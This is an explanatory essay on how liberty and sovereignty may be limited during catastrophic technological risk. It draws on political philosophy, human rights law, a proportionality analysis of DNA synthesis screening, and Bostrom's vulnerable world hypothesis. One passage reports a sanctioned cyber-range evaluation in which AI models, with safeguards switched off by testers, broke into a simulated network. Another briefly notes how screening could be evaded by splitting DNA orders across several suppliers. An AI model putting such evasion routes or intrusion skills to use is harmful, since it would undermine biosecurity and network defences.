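# Constitutional limits on liberty and sovereignty during a period of catastrophic technological risk

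## What do liberty, sovereignty and emergency power mean here?

With some technologies, a small group, a state or an accident could do more harm than ordinary institutions could absorb. Nuclear weapons are the familiar example, and engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are more recent candidates. The risk of such harm is a catastrophic risk. If the harm would be human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects, the usual term is existential risk. To prevent such harm, a government may need to search, monitor, forbid or seize in ways that free societies normally refuse, and states may need to let outsiders inspect or even overrule them. Philosophers and constitutional lawyers have long argued over when people should accept such powers and how to control them. Some of their disagreements arise because they mean different things by liberty, sovereignty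 or an emergency.

### Liberty

Isaiah Berlin's *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) is the best-known modern account of liberty as non-interference. On this account, people are free to the extent that no one else stops them from doing what they could otherwise do. Only deliberate interference by people counts, so being unable to jump ten feet into the air does not make someone unfree. By the same reasoning, a quarantine order enforced by the police takes away some of a person's political liberty, but an epidemic that keeps someone at home does not, even though that person loses a good deal.

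Berlin thought this liberty had to be limited. If everyone could interfere with everyone else, the strong would suppress the weak, so people must "give up some of our liberty to preserve the rest". But giving up all of it would defeat the purpose, and the classical liberals all wanted to keep some minimum area out of the state's reach, though they disagreed about its boundary. Berlin also pointed out that liberty in this sense depends on how much the government controls, not on who governs, so a liberal-minded despot could leave subjects with more of it than a democracy does.

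In *Domination and Subordination*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2026) starts from the opposite intuition, which goes back to Roman law, that a slave with a kind master is still a slave. For Pettit, one agent interferes with another's choice by removing an option, replacing it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do one of these. A person suffers domination when someone else has the power to interfere at will, whether or not they ever use it. Pettit gives the example of an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out at election time but chooses not to. The worker can speak freely only because the employer allows it. Liberty as non-domination is the absence of any such unchecked power. Writers in this tradition, who call themselves republicans after the Roman republic, often describe the power as "arbitrary", meaning uncontrolled but not necessarily unjust.

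Non-interference and non-domination both require only that something be absent. They differ from "positive" liberty, the other of Berlin's two concepts, which means being one's own master. Berlin distrusted positive liberty because rulers had so often coerced people in the name of what their "real" selves supposedly wanted.

These two conceptions of liberty can lead to very different judgements of the same surveillance programme. Suppose a government gives its security service the technical means to read every private message in the country, in order to catch anyone designing a lethal virus. In the first year the officers open few messages, arrest nobody wrongly and prevent no one from writing what they like. Someone who understands liberty as non-interference will find that people have lost very little of it, and may think the loss worthwhile if the programme stops even one attack. Someone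 who understands liberty as non-domination will say that the whole population lost some liberty on the first day, because the privacy of every message now depends on the officers' goodwill.

The historian of political thought Quentin Skinner took the republican side of this dispute when the website openDemocracy asked him about surveillance after Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures. He argued that the mere power to read someone's emails takes away liberty, and that promises to use the power only for the common good do not restore it. People who know of the surveillance may also begin to censor themselves, and Skinner thought that those who define liberty as non-interference should count this as a loss too. But he accepted that a state has a duty to provide security, which may require some surveillance. In that case, he argued, people must know in advance which activities the state watches,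 why it does so and what penalties they could face, and the agencies must answer to Parliament as well as to the executive.

Skinner offers these conditions as terms on which a democracy might compromise some liberty. On Pettit's definition, they also reduce domination, because a power dominates less when others effectively control it. If the officers in the example needed a judge's warrant for each message, and Parliament could close the programme, they might still open as many messages as before. Interference would be the same, but there would be less domination. Republicans disagree about whether familiar checks are strong enough to achieve this. *Surveillance, freedom and the republic* argues that surveillance power has outgrown the traditional republican remedies, and proposes a dedicated counter-power and stronger protection of privacy.

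A legislature might instead confine everyone to their homes for six weeks, under a law that has a fixed end date and that anyone can challenge in court. This lockdown would involve severe interference but comparatively little domination. Someone who cares only about non-interference could reasonably prefer the message-reading programme, while a republican could prefer the lockdown.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* entry describes critics who think non-domination is only an obscure name for being secure against interference. Republicans reply that people can become more secure because their master becomes kinder or because he loses power, but only his loss of power makes them freer. This matters in an emergency because officials who ask for new powers commonly offer their own good intentions as a safeguard. But republicans face a harder objection. In a community that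 regulated life down to the smallest detail, always under published and well-controlled rules, people would suffer little domination but have almost no choices, and few would want to live there. Non-interference therefore seems to have some value of its own, and an emergency law can fail by either standard.

### Sovereignty

Sovereignty is to states roughly what liberty is to persons, but it is also a power over persons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sovereignty* entry gives its core meaning as supreme authority within a territory. Authority here means a recognised right to command, not just the ability to force people to obey. Internal sovereignty is the final say over everyone inside the borders. In the United States, for example, the federal constitution overrides the government of Pennsylvania. External sovereignty is independence from outsiders, who may not interfere in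 how the state governs. It depends on recognition by other states, and the Charter of the United Nations protects it by prohibiting attacks on a state's political independence and sharply restricting intervention.

A state can be sovereign over some matters and not others. Many members of the European Union decide their own defence policy but manage trade and currency jointly under EU law. Similarly, a state could accept binding international inspection of its biological laboratories or its largest computing centres and still decide its own taxes, schools and policing. A state considering whether to give up sovereignty for safety therefore usually has to decide which powers to transfer, who should receive them, and how it could take them back.

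The modern idea of sovereignty arose from a search for safety. The French jurist Jean Bodin developed it in 1576, during a civil war between Calvinists and the Catholic monarchy, as the remedy for a society that no longer had any accepted final authority. Thomas Hobbes made a similar argument in England in the following century, and Skinner's account of how Hobbes changed his position shows how much depends on the definition of liberty. In 1640 Hobbes still accepted that people who live under another's will are unfree, and concluded that people who want peace must surrender their liberty to an absolute sovereign. By 1642 he had redefined liberty as the absence of external obstacles, so subjects could submit to the same sovereign and still count as free.

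Bodin and Hobbes placed the sovereign above human law. Later constitutions placed final authority in the people or in the constitution itself, so a government exercises sovereign powers but remains subject to law.

Republicans also apply their test to relations between states. A colony is dominated even if its imperial ruler does not interfere with it. Joseph Priestley made this point about the American colonies in 1769, arguing that a parliament that could make the colonists pay one penny could make them pay their last penny. On this view, a state gives up less by sharing control of an international inspectorate than by having to submit to a rival power's inspectors, even if it admits the same number of inspectors either way.

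### Limitation, derogation and suspension

Governments restrict rights through three different legal acts, which public debate often confuses. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main United Nations treaty in this area, provides for two.

A limitation is an ordinary restriction on a right that the law allows at any time. Freedom of assembly does not include a right to block a hospital entrance, and the right to privacy does not prevent a search under a warrant. The right stays in force, and the state must justify the restriction. Courts in many countries review that justification with a proportionality test. They ask whether the measure serves a legitimate aim, whether it works, whether a milder measure would be enough, and whether its benefits outweigh its harms.

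A derogation is a declared, temporary suspension of some of the state's duties to protect rights, used when an emergency makes the limits on rights allowed in normal times inadequate. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 29, States of Emergency (article 4)* (2001), an official interpretation of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, distinguishes derogation from these ordinary limits and confines it to the duration, geographical area and subject matter that the situation strictly requires. Under the General Comment, safeguards still govern what the state does during a derogation. A few rights, such as the right not to be tortured, are non-derogable, so no emergency can suspend them.

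A suspension of the constitution goes further, because the government declares that the constitution, or the part that binds the government, no longer applies. In November 2007 General Pervez Musharraf, then both president and army chief of Pakistan, put the constitution "in abeyance", ruled under a provisional order and removed judges who would not swear an oath to the order. Some constitutions allow a government to suspend particular articles temporarily. Although this is also called suspension, it belongs under derogation, because the rest of the constitution still controls who may do it and for how long.

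The message-reading programme could take any of these forms. As a limitation, it would operate under a permanent statute that requires officers to get a warrant against a named suspect. As a derogation, it might allow officers to read messages without warrants in one region for three months after a declared biological attack, and a legislature and courts could still end it. Under a suspension, officers could read any message, and no court could hear a complaint.

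The 2025 final report of the International Law Association's committee on human rights in emergencies divides recent cases into emergencies that states declared and notified to international bodies, those they declared only at home, and those they never declared. In practice, a government can use emergency power (power that normal law would not allow) without declaring an emergency, and describe it as an ordinary limitation. The absence of a declaration is therefore poor evidence that a country's normal rules still apply.

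### The time of perils

These legal and philosophical ideas are old, but the suggestion that humanity as a whole may be passing through one long emergency is newer. The astronomer Carl Sagan, in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), described a "time of perils" that technological civilisations may have to cross after they gain the means to destroy themselves and before they learn to restrain their use. Some survive it and others do not. The philosopher Derek Parfit, in the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011), thought that the next few centuries could be the most dangerous and decisive in human history, and that humanity would probably be safer if it survived them. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), dated the start of the period to the first atomic test in July 1945 and put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the coming century at about one in six, a figure that is his considered judgement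 rather than a measured frequency. Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" is the related but separate idea that some technologies would make devastation almost certain without much stronger government.

The "time of perils" view holds that risk is high now but will fall once institutions catch up or people settle beyond Earth. The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that its defenders give too little reason to expect a lasting fall. This dispute matters to constitution-makers because temporary powers suit a danger that passes. If the danger persists, each renewal of those powers brings them closer to being the normal form of government.

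Evidence from late 2026 supports at least the claim that dangerous abilities can arrive faster than expected. On December 1 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest cyber range, a simulated company network built for testing attacks. According to the abstract of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to see whether a model could find and exploit a route into a properly secured network where nobody had planted one. Ana Maria Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the range took five months to design, build and secure. GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished. The older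 GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. As recently as April, the institute had reported that a model could for the first time complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network.

The institute made the test easier for the models by disabling their cyber safeguards, so the result does not show what a member of the public could do with them. The news site Thesis9 also noted in *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Breaking into one company is far from a catastrophe, and defenders can use the same skill to find and close holes. But expert intrusion had become cheap within eight months, while legislation on technical subjects often takes years. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, admitted to having expected the range to last much longer.

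### Too weak or too strong

A government may be too weak to prevent a catastrophe, or so strong that its citizens can no longer remove it. The International Law Association (2020) acknowledged both dangers in an interim report. It noted that a genuine emergency may call for wider government discretion, but that governments have repeatedly used emergencies as a pretext to purge opponents, stifle dissent or remake the political system. The worst outcomes on both sides would be hard or impossible to reverse. Extinction is permanent, and a regime with good enough surveillance and weapons might become too entrenched for anyone to correct or remove, which is known as lock-in.

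Pettit describes the constitutional problem as guarding against the guardian, and identifies three ways a state might dominate its people. It might keep them inside its borders against their will, treat individuals differently as it pleases, or impose whatever general laws it likes. Pettit's safeguards are, respectively, a constitutional right to leave, independent courts that hold officials to general rules, and elections backed by citizens' freedom to contest decisions in court, in the media and in the streets. Emergency measures can weaken each protection. Governments close borders, detain selected people without trial, rule by decree and postpone elections, sometimes for good reasons.

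Gains in safety do not always require an equal loss of freedom from domination. A warrant requirement may slow an investigation by hours, which could matter a great deal during an attack but hardly at all in a programme that runs for years. A later independent audit need not slow the investigation at all. The difficult cases are those in which a check could let the catastrophe happen through delay, publicity or a hostile vote.

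## How should liberty and security be weighed against each other?

Arguments for protective powers often start from the claim that nobody can enjoy any liberty without being reasonably safe. Thomas Hobbes built a theory of government on this claim in *Leviathan* (1651). Without a common power to keep order, he argued, anyone may attack anyone, and people have little reason to farm, build or trade because they cannot count on keeping the results. To escape this condition, they agree with one another to obey a sovereign in exchange for protection. Their duty to obey lasts only as long as the sovereign can protect them. They also keep a right to resist anyone who comes to kill or imprison them, since they made the agreement to preserve their lives.

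Hobbes thought that any division of the sovereign's power would lead back to civil war, so subjects had to give up almost all their liberty at once. John Locke later objected that people who accepted such terms would be guarding themselves against polecats and foxes while thinking it safe to be eaten by lions. A modern state facing the risk of engineered pathogens already keeps order, so it must instead decide whether the security gained from one more power justifies the liberty lost.

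Hobbes's starting point still has defenders. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2009), in *Security as a Basic Right (After 9/11)*, considered whether security might be a precondition for enjoying any rights at all. If rights are worth nothing without security, then people who would rather keep their rights and accept more danger are making a mistake. But this is a weaker argument for giving up rights than it seems, because people need a good deal of security before a right to speak is useful to them, but not the last small increment, and they also need security against the police.

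### The security–liberty frontier

In *Terror in the Balance*, the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule (2007) replaced Hobbes's single large bargain with a choice at the margin. Suppose someone plots every policy a government could adopt on a graph, with security on one axis and liberty on the other. Replacing an airport search that humiliates passengers and misses weapons with a better one would increase both. Once the government has made all such improvements, it is on the frontier, where it can increase one only by reducing the other. They argue that it should then choose the point that does the most good overall. That point moves towards security when a threat grows, because security becomes more valuable, and moves back when the threat fades.

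*Online Symposium* (Opinio Juris, 2007), in introducing the book, says the existence of the security-liberty frontier "appears unassailable", and Vermeule (2014) maintained in *Security and Liberty* that none of the many critiques had undermined it. Both are probably right, but mostly because the idea follows from the definition of waste. It does not show that any real government has reached the frontier. A minister who says citizens must accept less freedom for more safety is assuming that no better-designed measure is available, and someone should check that assumption.

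Posner and Vermeule's more controversial claim is that the executive should have wide latitude to balance liberty against security in an emergency, and that judges should neither second-guess its security policy nor block it on constitutional grounds. They argue that the executive has the intelligence reports and can act faster than judges, who know less and rely on precedents from calmer times. They accept that officials will sometimes panic or abuse their powers, but doubt that courts could correct enough of these errors to make up for the delays and mistakes that courts would add.

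In *Foolish Deference*, Aziz Huq (2007) answered the case for deference by pointing to George W. Bush's administration, which in his view showed mounting evidence of negligence and had an interest in presenting the fight against terrorism as a continuous crisis. A review with the same title as the book it discusses, *Terror in the Balance*, accepted for the sake of argument that officials mean as well in security policy as elsewhere, but argued that judges should still make sure that the proposed action is reasonable, as they do with other agencies. The case for deference is strongest in the first hours of an attack and much weaker for a programme that will run for years.

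### Waldron's objections to balancing

Waldron's "Security and Liberty: The Image of Balance" (2003) criticizes the idea that liberty and security are balanced against each other. Waldron first asks whose liberty is reduced for whose security. After the attacks of September 2001, most Americans gave up very little. The people the government detained and questioned were mostly foreigners, and many were Muslims. The majority therefore gained safety through other people's loss of liberty, not by giving up some of their own, as the image of a balance suggests. A graph of everyone's liberty against everyone's security cannot show this.

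Waldron also doubted that rights should be weighed against security at all. Many people think of a right as protection against exactly this kind of calculation. Courts, for example, keep a high standard of proof even though they know it will free some dangerous defendants. A right that gives way whenever it places a greater burden on other people is not much of a right. Rights can still conflict with one another, and a government has a duty to protect people's lives. But on this view, the government must show such a conflict, not just that respecting the right has become more burdensome.

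Waldron's other two objections concern consequences. One is that a restriction provides no security unless it works, and he suspected that some restrictions mainly reassure the public or satisfy a wish to hit back. The other is that the state becomes more powerful whenever people lose a liberty against it. Republican theorists would object to the domination, but someone who cares only about physical safety also has reason to worry, because states have killed and imprisoned great numbers of their own people.

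Vermeule complains that some critics redefine liberty as a part of security, or security as a part of liberty. That is a fair reply to anyone who denies that hard trade-offs exist, but it doesn't answer Waldron's questions about distribution and effectiveness. A defender of the frontier can address those questions by counting the effects on each group separately and asking for evidence that the measure works. The remaining disagreement is over whether some rights should be exempt from the calculation.

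### Mill's poison register and Rawls's priority of liberty

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may coerce adults only to prevent harm to others, not for their own good. He allowed coercion against conduct that creates a definite risk of harm, so a government can act before anyone is injured. But he warned that governments can abuse the power to prevent crime more easily than the power to punish it, because almost anything people do could make some crime easier.

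Mill's example of the sale of poisons anticipates the problem of dual-use technology. If people bought poison only to commit murder, he wrote, the state could ban it. But people also need it for innocent purposes, and a ban would prevent those too. He proposed that sellers label poisons and record the time of each sale, the buyer's name and address, the quantity and the stated purpose. This would create a record of a murderer's purchase without making poison much harder for honest buyers to get.

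A register of poison sales works because the police can arrest a poisoner after one death, and because most would-be poisoners fear arrest. Neither is true of someone who releases a pandemic virus and does not expect to survive it. Mill's principle would allow a government to go further here, but gives little guidance on how far. If any chance of harm justifies regulation, the state could regulate nearly everything, since a person with a cough might start an epidemic. But if only a definite risk justifies it, a one-in-a-million chance of killing millions may never qualify. The philosopher Joel Feinberg later suggested that the required probability of harm should fall with the gravity of the harm and rise with the value of the conduct that might cause it. This is sensible, but it requires the weighing that a fixed principle might have avoided.

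John Rawls tried harder to keep basic liberties out of such calculations. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he gave them priority, so that a government may restrict them only for the sake of liberty and never for greater wealth or general welfare. His list includes political rights, freedom of speech, thought and conscience, freedom of the person and protection from arbitrary arrest, but not every freedom to buy and sell. Rawls would therefore treat a rule about who may order dangerous DNA differently from a programme for reading everyone's messages, even if both cut the risk by the same amount.

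A pandemic that killed most citizens would also end their liberties, so Rawls's priority rule does not forbid strong precautions. His standard of evidence does limit them, however. In discussing freedom of conscience, he allowed restrictions only where people can reasonably expect damage to public order, based on evidence and reasoning that everyone can accept. A danger that is merely conceivable does not meet this standard. The standard is also difficult for governments to meet when their evidence is secret, as it may well be if publishing the details would help an attacker.

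### The proportionality test applied to DNA screening

Laboratories routinely order custom-made DNA from commercial suppliers. In 2002 researchers chemically synthesised poliovirus, showing that the same technology could produce a dangerous virus. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), private organisations developed screening software in the mid-2000s for suppliers to use voluntarily. The software compares each order with known dangerous sequences, and the supplier may also check who the customer is and why they want the DNA.

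Governments are now making these checks compulsory. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, a White House policy of 5 November 2026 requires researchers with federal life-science funding to buy only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA), verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The European Commission's proposed *European Biotech Act* (2025) would go beyond publicly funded research. European courts would probably apply the proportionality test to such a law because it affects customers' privacy, scientific freedom and the freedom to run a business.

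Preventing epidemics is clearly a legitimate aim for compulsory DNA synthesis screening. A court should still ask the government to state the aim narrowly, such as keeping the DNA of potential pandemic pathogens away from people with no good reason to have it, because an aim as broad as "biosecurity" could justify almost any check. The court should also look for other motives. Leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA signed an open letter supporting compulsory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Their support suggests that the industry can bear the cost, but large firms can also benefit from rules that smaller rivals struggle to meet. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, lists such regulatory capture among the main policy challenges, while Hovde, Weathers and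 Franz (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, argue that a uniform standard would help prevent it.

**Does it work?** Compulsory screening would work only partly. Using a model, the research institute RAND estimated in *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) that it would stop about 35 per cent of attacks, with a plausible range of 23 to 49 per cent. Most of the remaining attackers would order from foreign suppliers. Sentinel Bio, a philanthropic biosecurity fund, provided some of the study's funding. The American policy has further gaps. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reported a warning from Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that an attacker could order short fragments from several companies and join them together. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins added that there are many ways to modify DNA without making it from scratch.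 Stopping about a third of attacks would still meet this step of the test, which requires a real contribution to the aim, not a complete solution.

**Is there a milder way?** The UK Government chose voluntary guidance in October 2024, when it thought that wider access to synthetic DNA might bring a small increase in risk. A government could also make screening a condition of research funding. RAND compared both with a compulsory rule over ten years:

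| Option for the EU | Attacks stopped | Average yearly cost | Average yearly benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary code | 1% | €38 million | €180 million |
| Condition of EU research funding | 6% | €140 million | €920 million |
| Compulsory for all | 35% | €660 million | €4.1 billion |

On these figures, neither alternative comes close to achieving the same aim, so a compulsory rule passes the test, but its details need the same scrutiny. Suppliers could check orders without checking customers, but some dangerous sequences have legitimate uses in vaccine research, so someone has to find out who is ordering them. That reason for checking customers does not apply to harmless sequences. A bill in the U.S. Senate, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, would exempt clearly harmless products from customer checks and let suppliers offer faster review to universities and other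 institutions with a good record. This would reduce the total burden, but Waldron would want to know how it affects independent researchers.

**Do the benefits outweigh the harms?** For most customers the harms look small. RAND expects suppliers to flag between 0.5 and 4 per cent of DNA orders and to release nearly all of them after review, wrongly rejecting at most about one order in 900. DNA would cost about 20 per cent more if suppliers and laboratories passed on all their costs, but total research costs would rise by no more than 0.2 per cent because DNA is such a small part of research budgets. Orders in the EU would fall by about 0.6 per cent. RAND estimates that the net benefit would average €3.5 billion a year. Its headline figure of €4.6 billion is for 2036 alone.

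RAND counts the costs of administration, compliance, screening and lost research. It does not count the loss of customers' privacy or the risk that an official will misuse eight years of records about who is studying what. Those losses may well be modest here, and the Senate bill would protect customer information in some submissions from public-records requests. But a court that considered only RAND's totals would be weighing security against money and overlooking much of the loss of liberty.

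### Very small probabilities and very large harms

Most of the €4.1 billion benefit comes from events that will probably not happen in any given year. RAND assumed a 1 per cent chance in 2027 of a biological event about as harmful as COVID-19, based on a survey of experts who put the yearly probability at 1.5 per cent. Each such event would cost the EU between €12 trillion and €28 trillion. The rule did more harm than good in about 7 per cent of RAND's 1,000 simulations, mostly because the simulated risk was low. It would stop being worthwhile on average if the yearly chance of such an event were below 0.06 per cent.

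A measure passes a cost-benefit test if the reduction in the yearly probability of harm, multiplied by the size of that harm, is greater than the measure's yearly cost. If a pandemic would cause €20 trillion of harm and a programme to prevent it costs €660 million a year, the programme has to reduce the yearly probability by only about one in 30,000. Nobody could observe a change that small, so a government might run the programme for a century without a pandemic and still not know whether the programme had any effect.

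The larger the harm, the smaller the reduction in probability needed to justify a measure. If the harm were a thousand times greater, as it might be if it included the loss of humanity's future, a reduction of one in 30 million would be enough. Even if the government made the cost a hundred times greater by adding home searches or constant monitoring of biologists, the measure would still pass if it reduced the probability by one in 300,000. With figures like these, the last step of the test approves mild and harsh measures alike. The result depends almost entirely on a probability that experts have estimated but cannot check against an observed frequency, and a small error in their estimate matters more than any loss of liberty.

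One remedy is to apply the last step to each addition separately. By RAND's figures, moving from a funding condition to a compulsory rule costs an extra €520 million a year and brings an extra €3.2 billion in benefits, so the extra restriction is justified. Monitoring every biologist would likewise have to be justified by how far it reduces the risk that remains after screening. Another remedy is to count remote harms on both sides. If a one-in-a-million chance of a pandemic is large enough to matter, so is a one-in-a-million chance that the rule delays a vital vaccine, or that a future government uses the monitoring system to stay in power. These probabilities are just as hard to estimate, so the calculation may not give a clear answer, but it no longer favours the restriction automatically. The third remedy, found in Rawls and in the non-derogable rights of human rights treaties, is to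 rule out certain measures however large their expected benefit. Anyone who adopts it has to accept that, in some imaginable case, keeping to the rule would be disastrous.

### Precaution, fear and waiting for proof

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein warned against letting worst cases decide policy. He criticised the strong version of the precautionary principle, under which governments should regulate any possible danger even if the evidence is speculative. He argued that this principle cannot guide anyone, because regulation carries possible dangers too. Read strictly, it would forbid both unscreened DNA sales and any screening that might slow medical research. In Sunstein's view, the principle seems to give clear guidance only because people notice some dangers and overlook others.

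Sunstein blames part of this on probability neglect. When an outcome is frightening enough, people react to how bad it would be and hardly at all to how likely it is. He cites an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, whose participants would typically pay $7 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of an electric shock and only $10 to avoid a 99 per cent chance. Fear like this is especially dangerous to liberty when a majority can put the burden on somebody else.

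Sunstein's remedies, as Sagar summarises them in *Who Holds the Balance*, start with cost–benefit analysis that uses realistic probabilities. In his view, courts should insist that the legislature formally approve measures that infringe liberty, rather than strike the balance themselves. They should also be sceptical of restrictions on particular groups and treat liberties as valuable protection against an overbearing state. This is less deferential than Posner and Vermeule's position, although Sunstein shares their doubt that judges are good at assessing threats. His approach does not solve the problem that a frightened legislature may approve such measures by a large majority.

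The standard reply to Sunstein is that waiting for proof may be fatal. Societies learned to regulate aircraft and medicines largely from accidents, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2002 that nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe by trial and error. An engineered pandemic might leave survivors who could learn from it and still do far too much harm to justify waiting for one. The absence of past disasters is also weak evidence that a new technology is safe. Sunstein partly agrees, and allows governments to take precautions against a catastrophic worst case when nobody can assign probabilities, provided that they consider the costs and do not create comparable dangers elsewhere.

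Even when a government cannot wait for proof of a risk, it can be asked for evidence. It can show that the dangerous step is physically possible, as the poliovirus experiment did, and publish independent estimates of the risk. It can also test whether a measure would still be worthwhile if those estimates were badly wrong. Compulsory DNA screening does fairly well on this test, because its average net benefit would disappear only if the experts had overestimated the risk by a factor of more than ten. Measures that are harsher or harder to reverse should have to remain worthwhile under larger errors. Even a mild measure can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. The Senate bill would require the government to review its screening rules at least every two years, but it contains no sunset clause.

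## Can a dangerous technology justify a far more intrusive state?

RAND estimates that compulsory DNA screening would stop about a third of attacks. That reduction would be well worth having against attacks on the scale of COVID-19, but it would hardly change the outcome if many people could each release a pathogen that would kill a billion. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what kind of state and world order could survive a technology like that.

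### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Inventions cannot be undone, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball through luck rather than care.

Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, nobody knew that a bomb would require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that Szilard instead found a way to make a bomb from glass, metal and a battery. To persuade other physicists to stop publishing, Szilard would have to tell them why, which would spread the secret. If the government banned nuclear physics, the students it excluded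 would try to guess the reason. In the more optimistic version, people abandon the cities and live without glass or electricity, under constant surveillance and frequent police raids. In the more pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

The vulnerable world hypothesis generalises from this story. It holds that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation "extremely likely", unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall of more than half in world GDP lasting over a decade. This is well short of extinction, but 15 per cent is more than twice the share of the population killed by the two world wars and the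 Spanish flu combined.

Bostrom calls the present world order the "semi-anarchic default condition" and identifies three features of it. First, states' capacity for preventive policing is too limited to reliably stop an individual or small group from doing something illegal, even if more than 99 per cent of the population strongly condemns it. Second, global governance is too weak to reliably make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. Third, people have diverse motives. Many act for money, power or convenience, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves.

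Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

### Four kinds of vulnerability

| Type | How devastation would come about | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people can cause it | Easy nukes |
| 2a | Powerful actors, usually states, have strong incentives to use a devastating weapon | Safe first strike |
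| 2b | Great numbers of people gain from doing something slightly harmful | Worse global warming |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden flaw, and nobody intends any harm | Surprising strangelets |

Whether a technology creates a Type 1 vulnerability depends on how easy an attack is and how much harm it does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years.

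In "safe first strike", nuclear weapons remain as hard to build as they are now, but states can track each other's missile submarines and cannot detect a launch in time to respond. Whoever strikes first survives, so each side has reason to attack out of fear of the other. In "worse global warming", the climate is so sensitive that ordinary emissions raise temperatures by 15 or 20 degrees. Nobody can cause or prevent the disaster alone.

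"Surprising strangelets" is about a physics experiment that turns the Earth into an exotic form of matter. Physicists have calculated that the chance of this is negligible, but such calculations can be wrong. American scientists predicted that the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 would yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would not contribute.

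### Why Bostrom turns to policing and global governance

Bostrom considers four general responses: restricting technological development, changing people's motives, making preventive policing extremely effective, and establishing effective global governance.

Stopping technological development altogether would mean stopping almost all invention everywhere, and Bostrom would count the resulting permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. He instead favours slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which he calls "differential technological development". For example, a funder might support disease outbreak monitoring but hesitate to fund cheaper DNA synthesis machines. This approach can delay the danger, but it is not enough if destroying things is permanently easier than protecting them.

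Changing motives would help even less against easy mass destruction. Bostrom suggests that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation might reduce that risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take. If a thousand people are willing, the number needed might be equally likely to fall between 1 and 10, between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000. Halving the thousand then helps only if more than 500 are needed, and the chance of that on this logarithmic scale is about a tenth. If a million people were willing, and the number needed could be anywhere up to a million on the same scale, halving them would remove only about a twentieth of the risk.

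Policing and global governance are more general because they can block a destructive act whatever the technology or motive. Policing acts on individuals and small groups. It cannot prevent a nuclear first strike, because the attacker is a state, but an international authority that could disarm and inspect both sides might. Some dangers would require both policing and global governance. If one release of a pathogen could kill billions, any country that failed to monitor its population would endanger everyone. Bostrom compares such a country, even one that refused because its constitution protects privacy, to a failed state that shelters terrorists.

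### The high-tech panopticon

Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon" to show what extremely effective policing might look like. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the video and sound in real time and passes anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. People may remove the tag only where other sensors can watch them. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide identities until an investigation needs them, and both software and human overseers monitor the officers. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers how else a government could use the system.

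Bostrom calculated that monitoring everyone on Earth would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP if the price fell to about US$140 per person per year. For the roughly 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, the total would be about $1.1 trillion a year. He thought the system might even save money by preventing ordinary crime. However, the $140 price is hypothetical, and his calculation leaves out the value of lost privacy.

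Bostrom considers building such a system before a black ball appears and leaving it mostly unused. He reasons that it would take many years to build, while a blogger could explain tomorrow how to turn a newly published laboratory result into a weapon. He admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government would only have to switch the system on. As a safeguard, the design might require permission from several independent bodies before anyone could use it. On Pettit's view of liberty, people would still lose some freedom as soon as the government installed the system, unless those bodies could really refuse permission.

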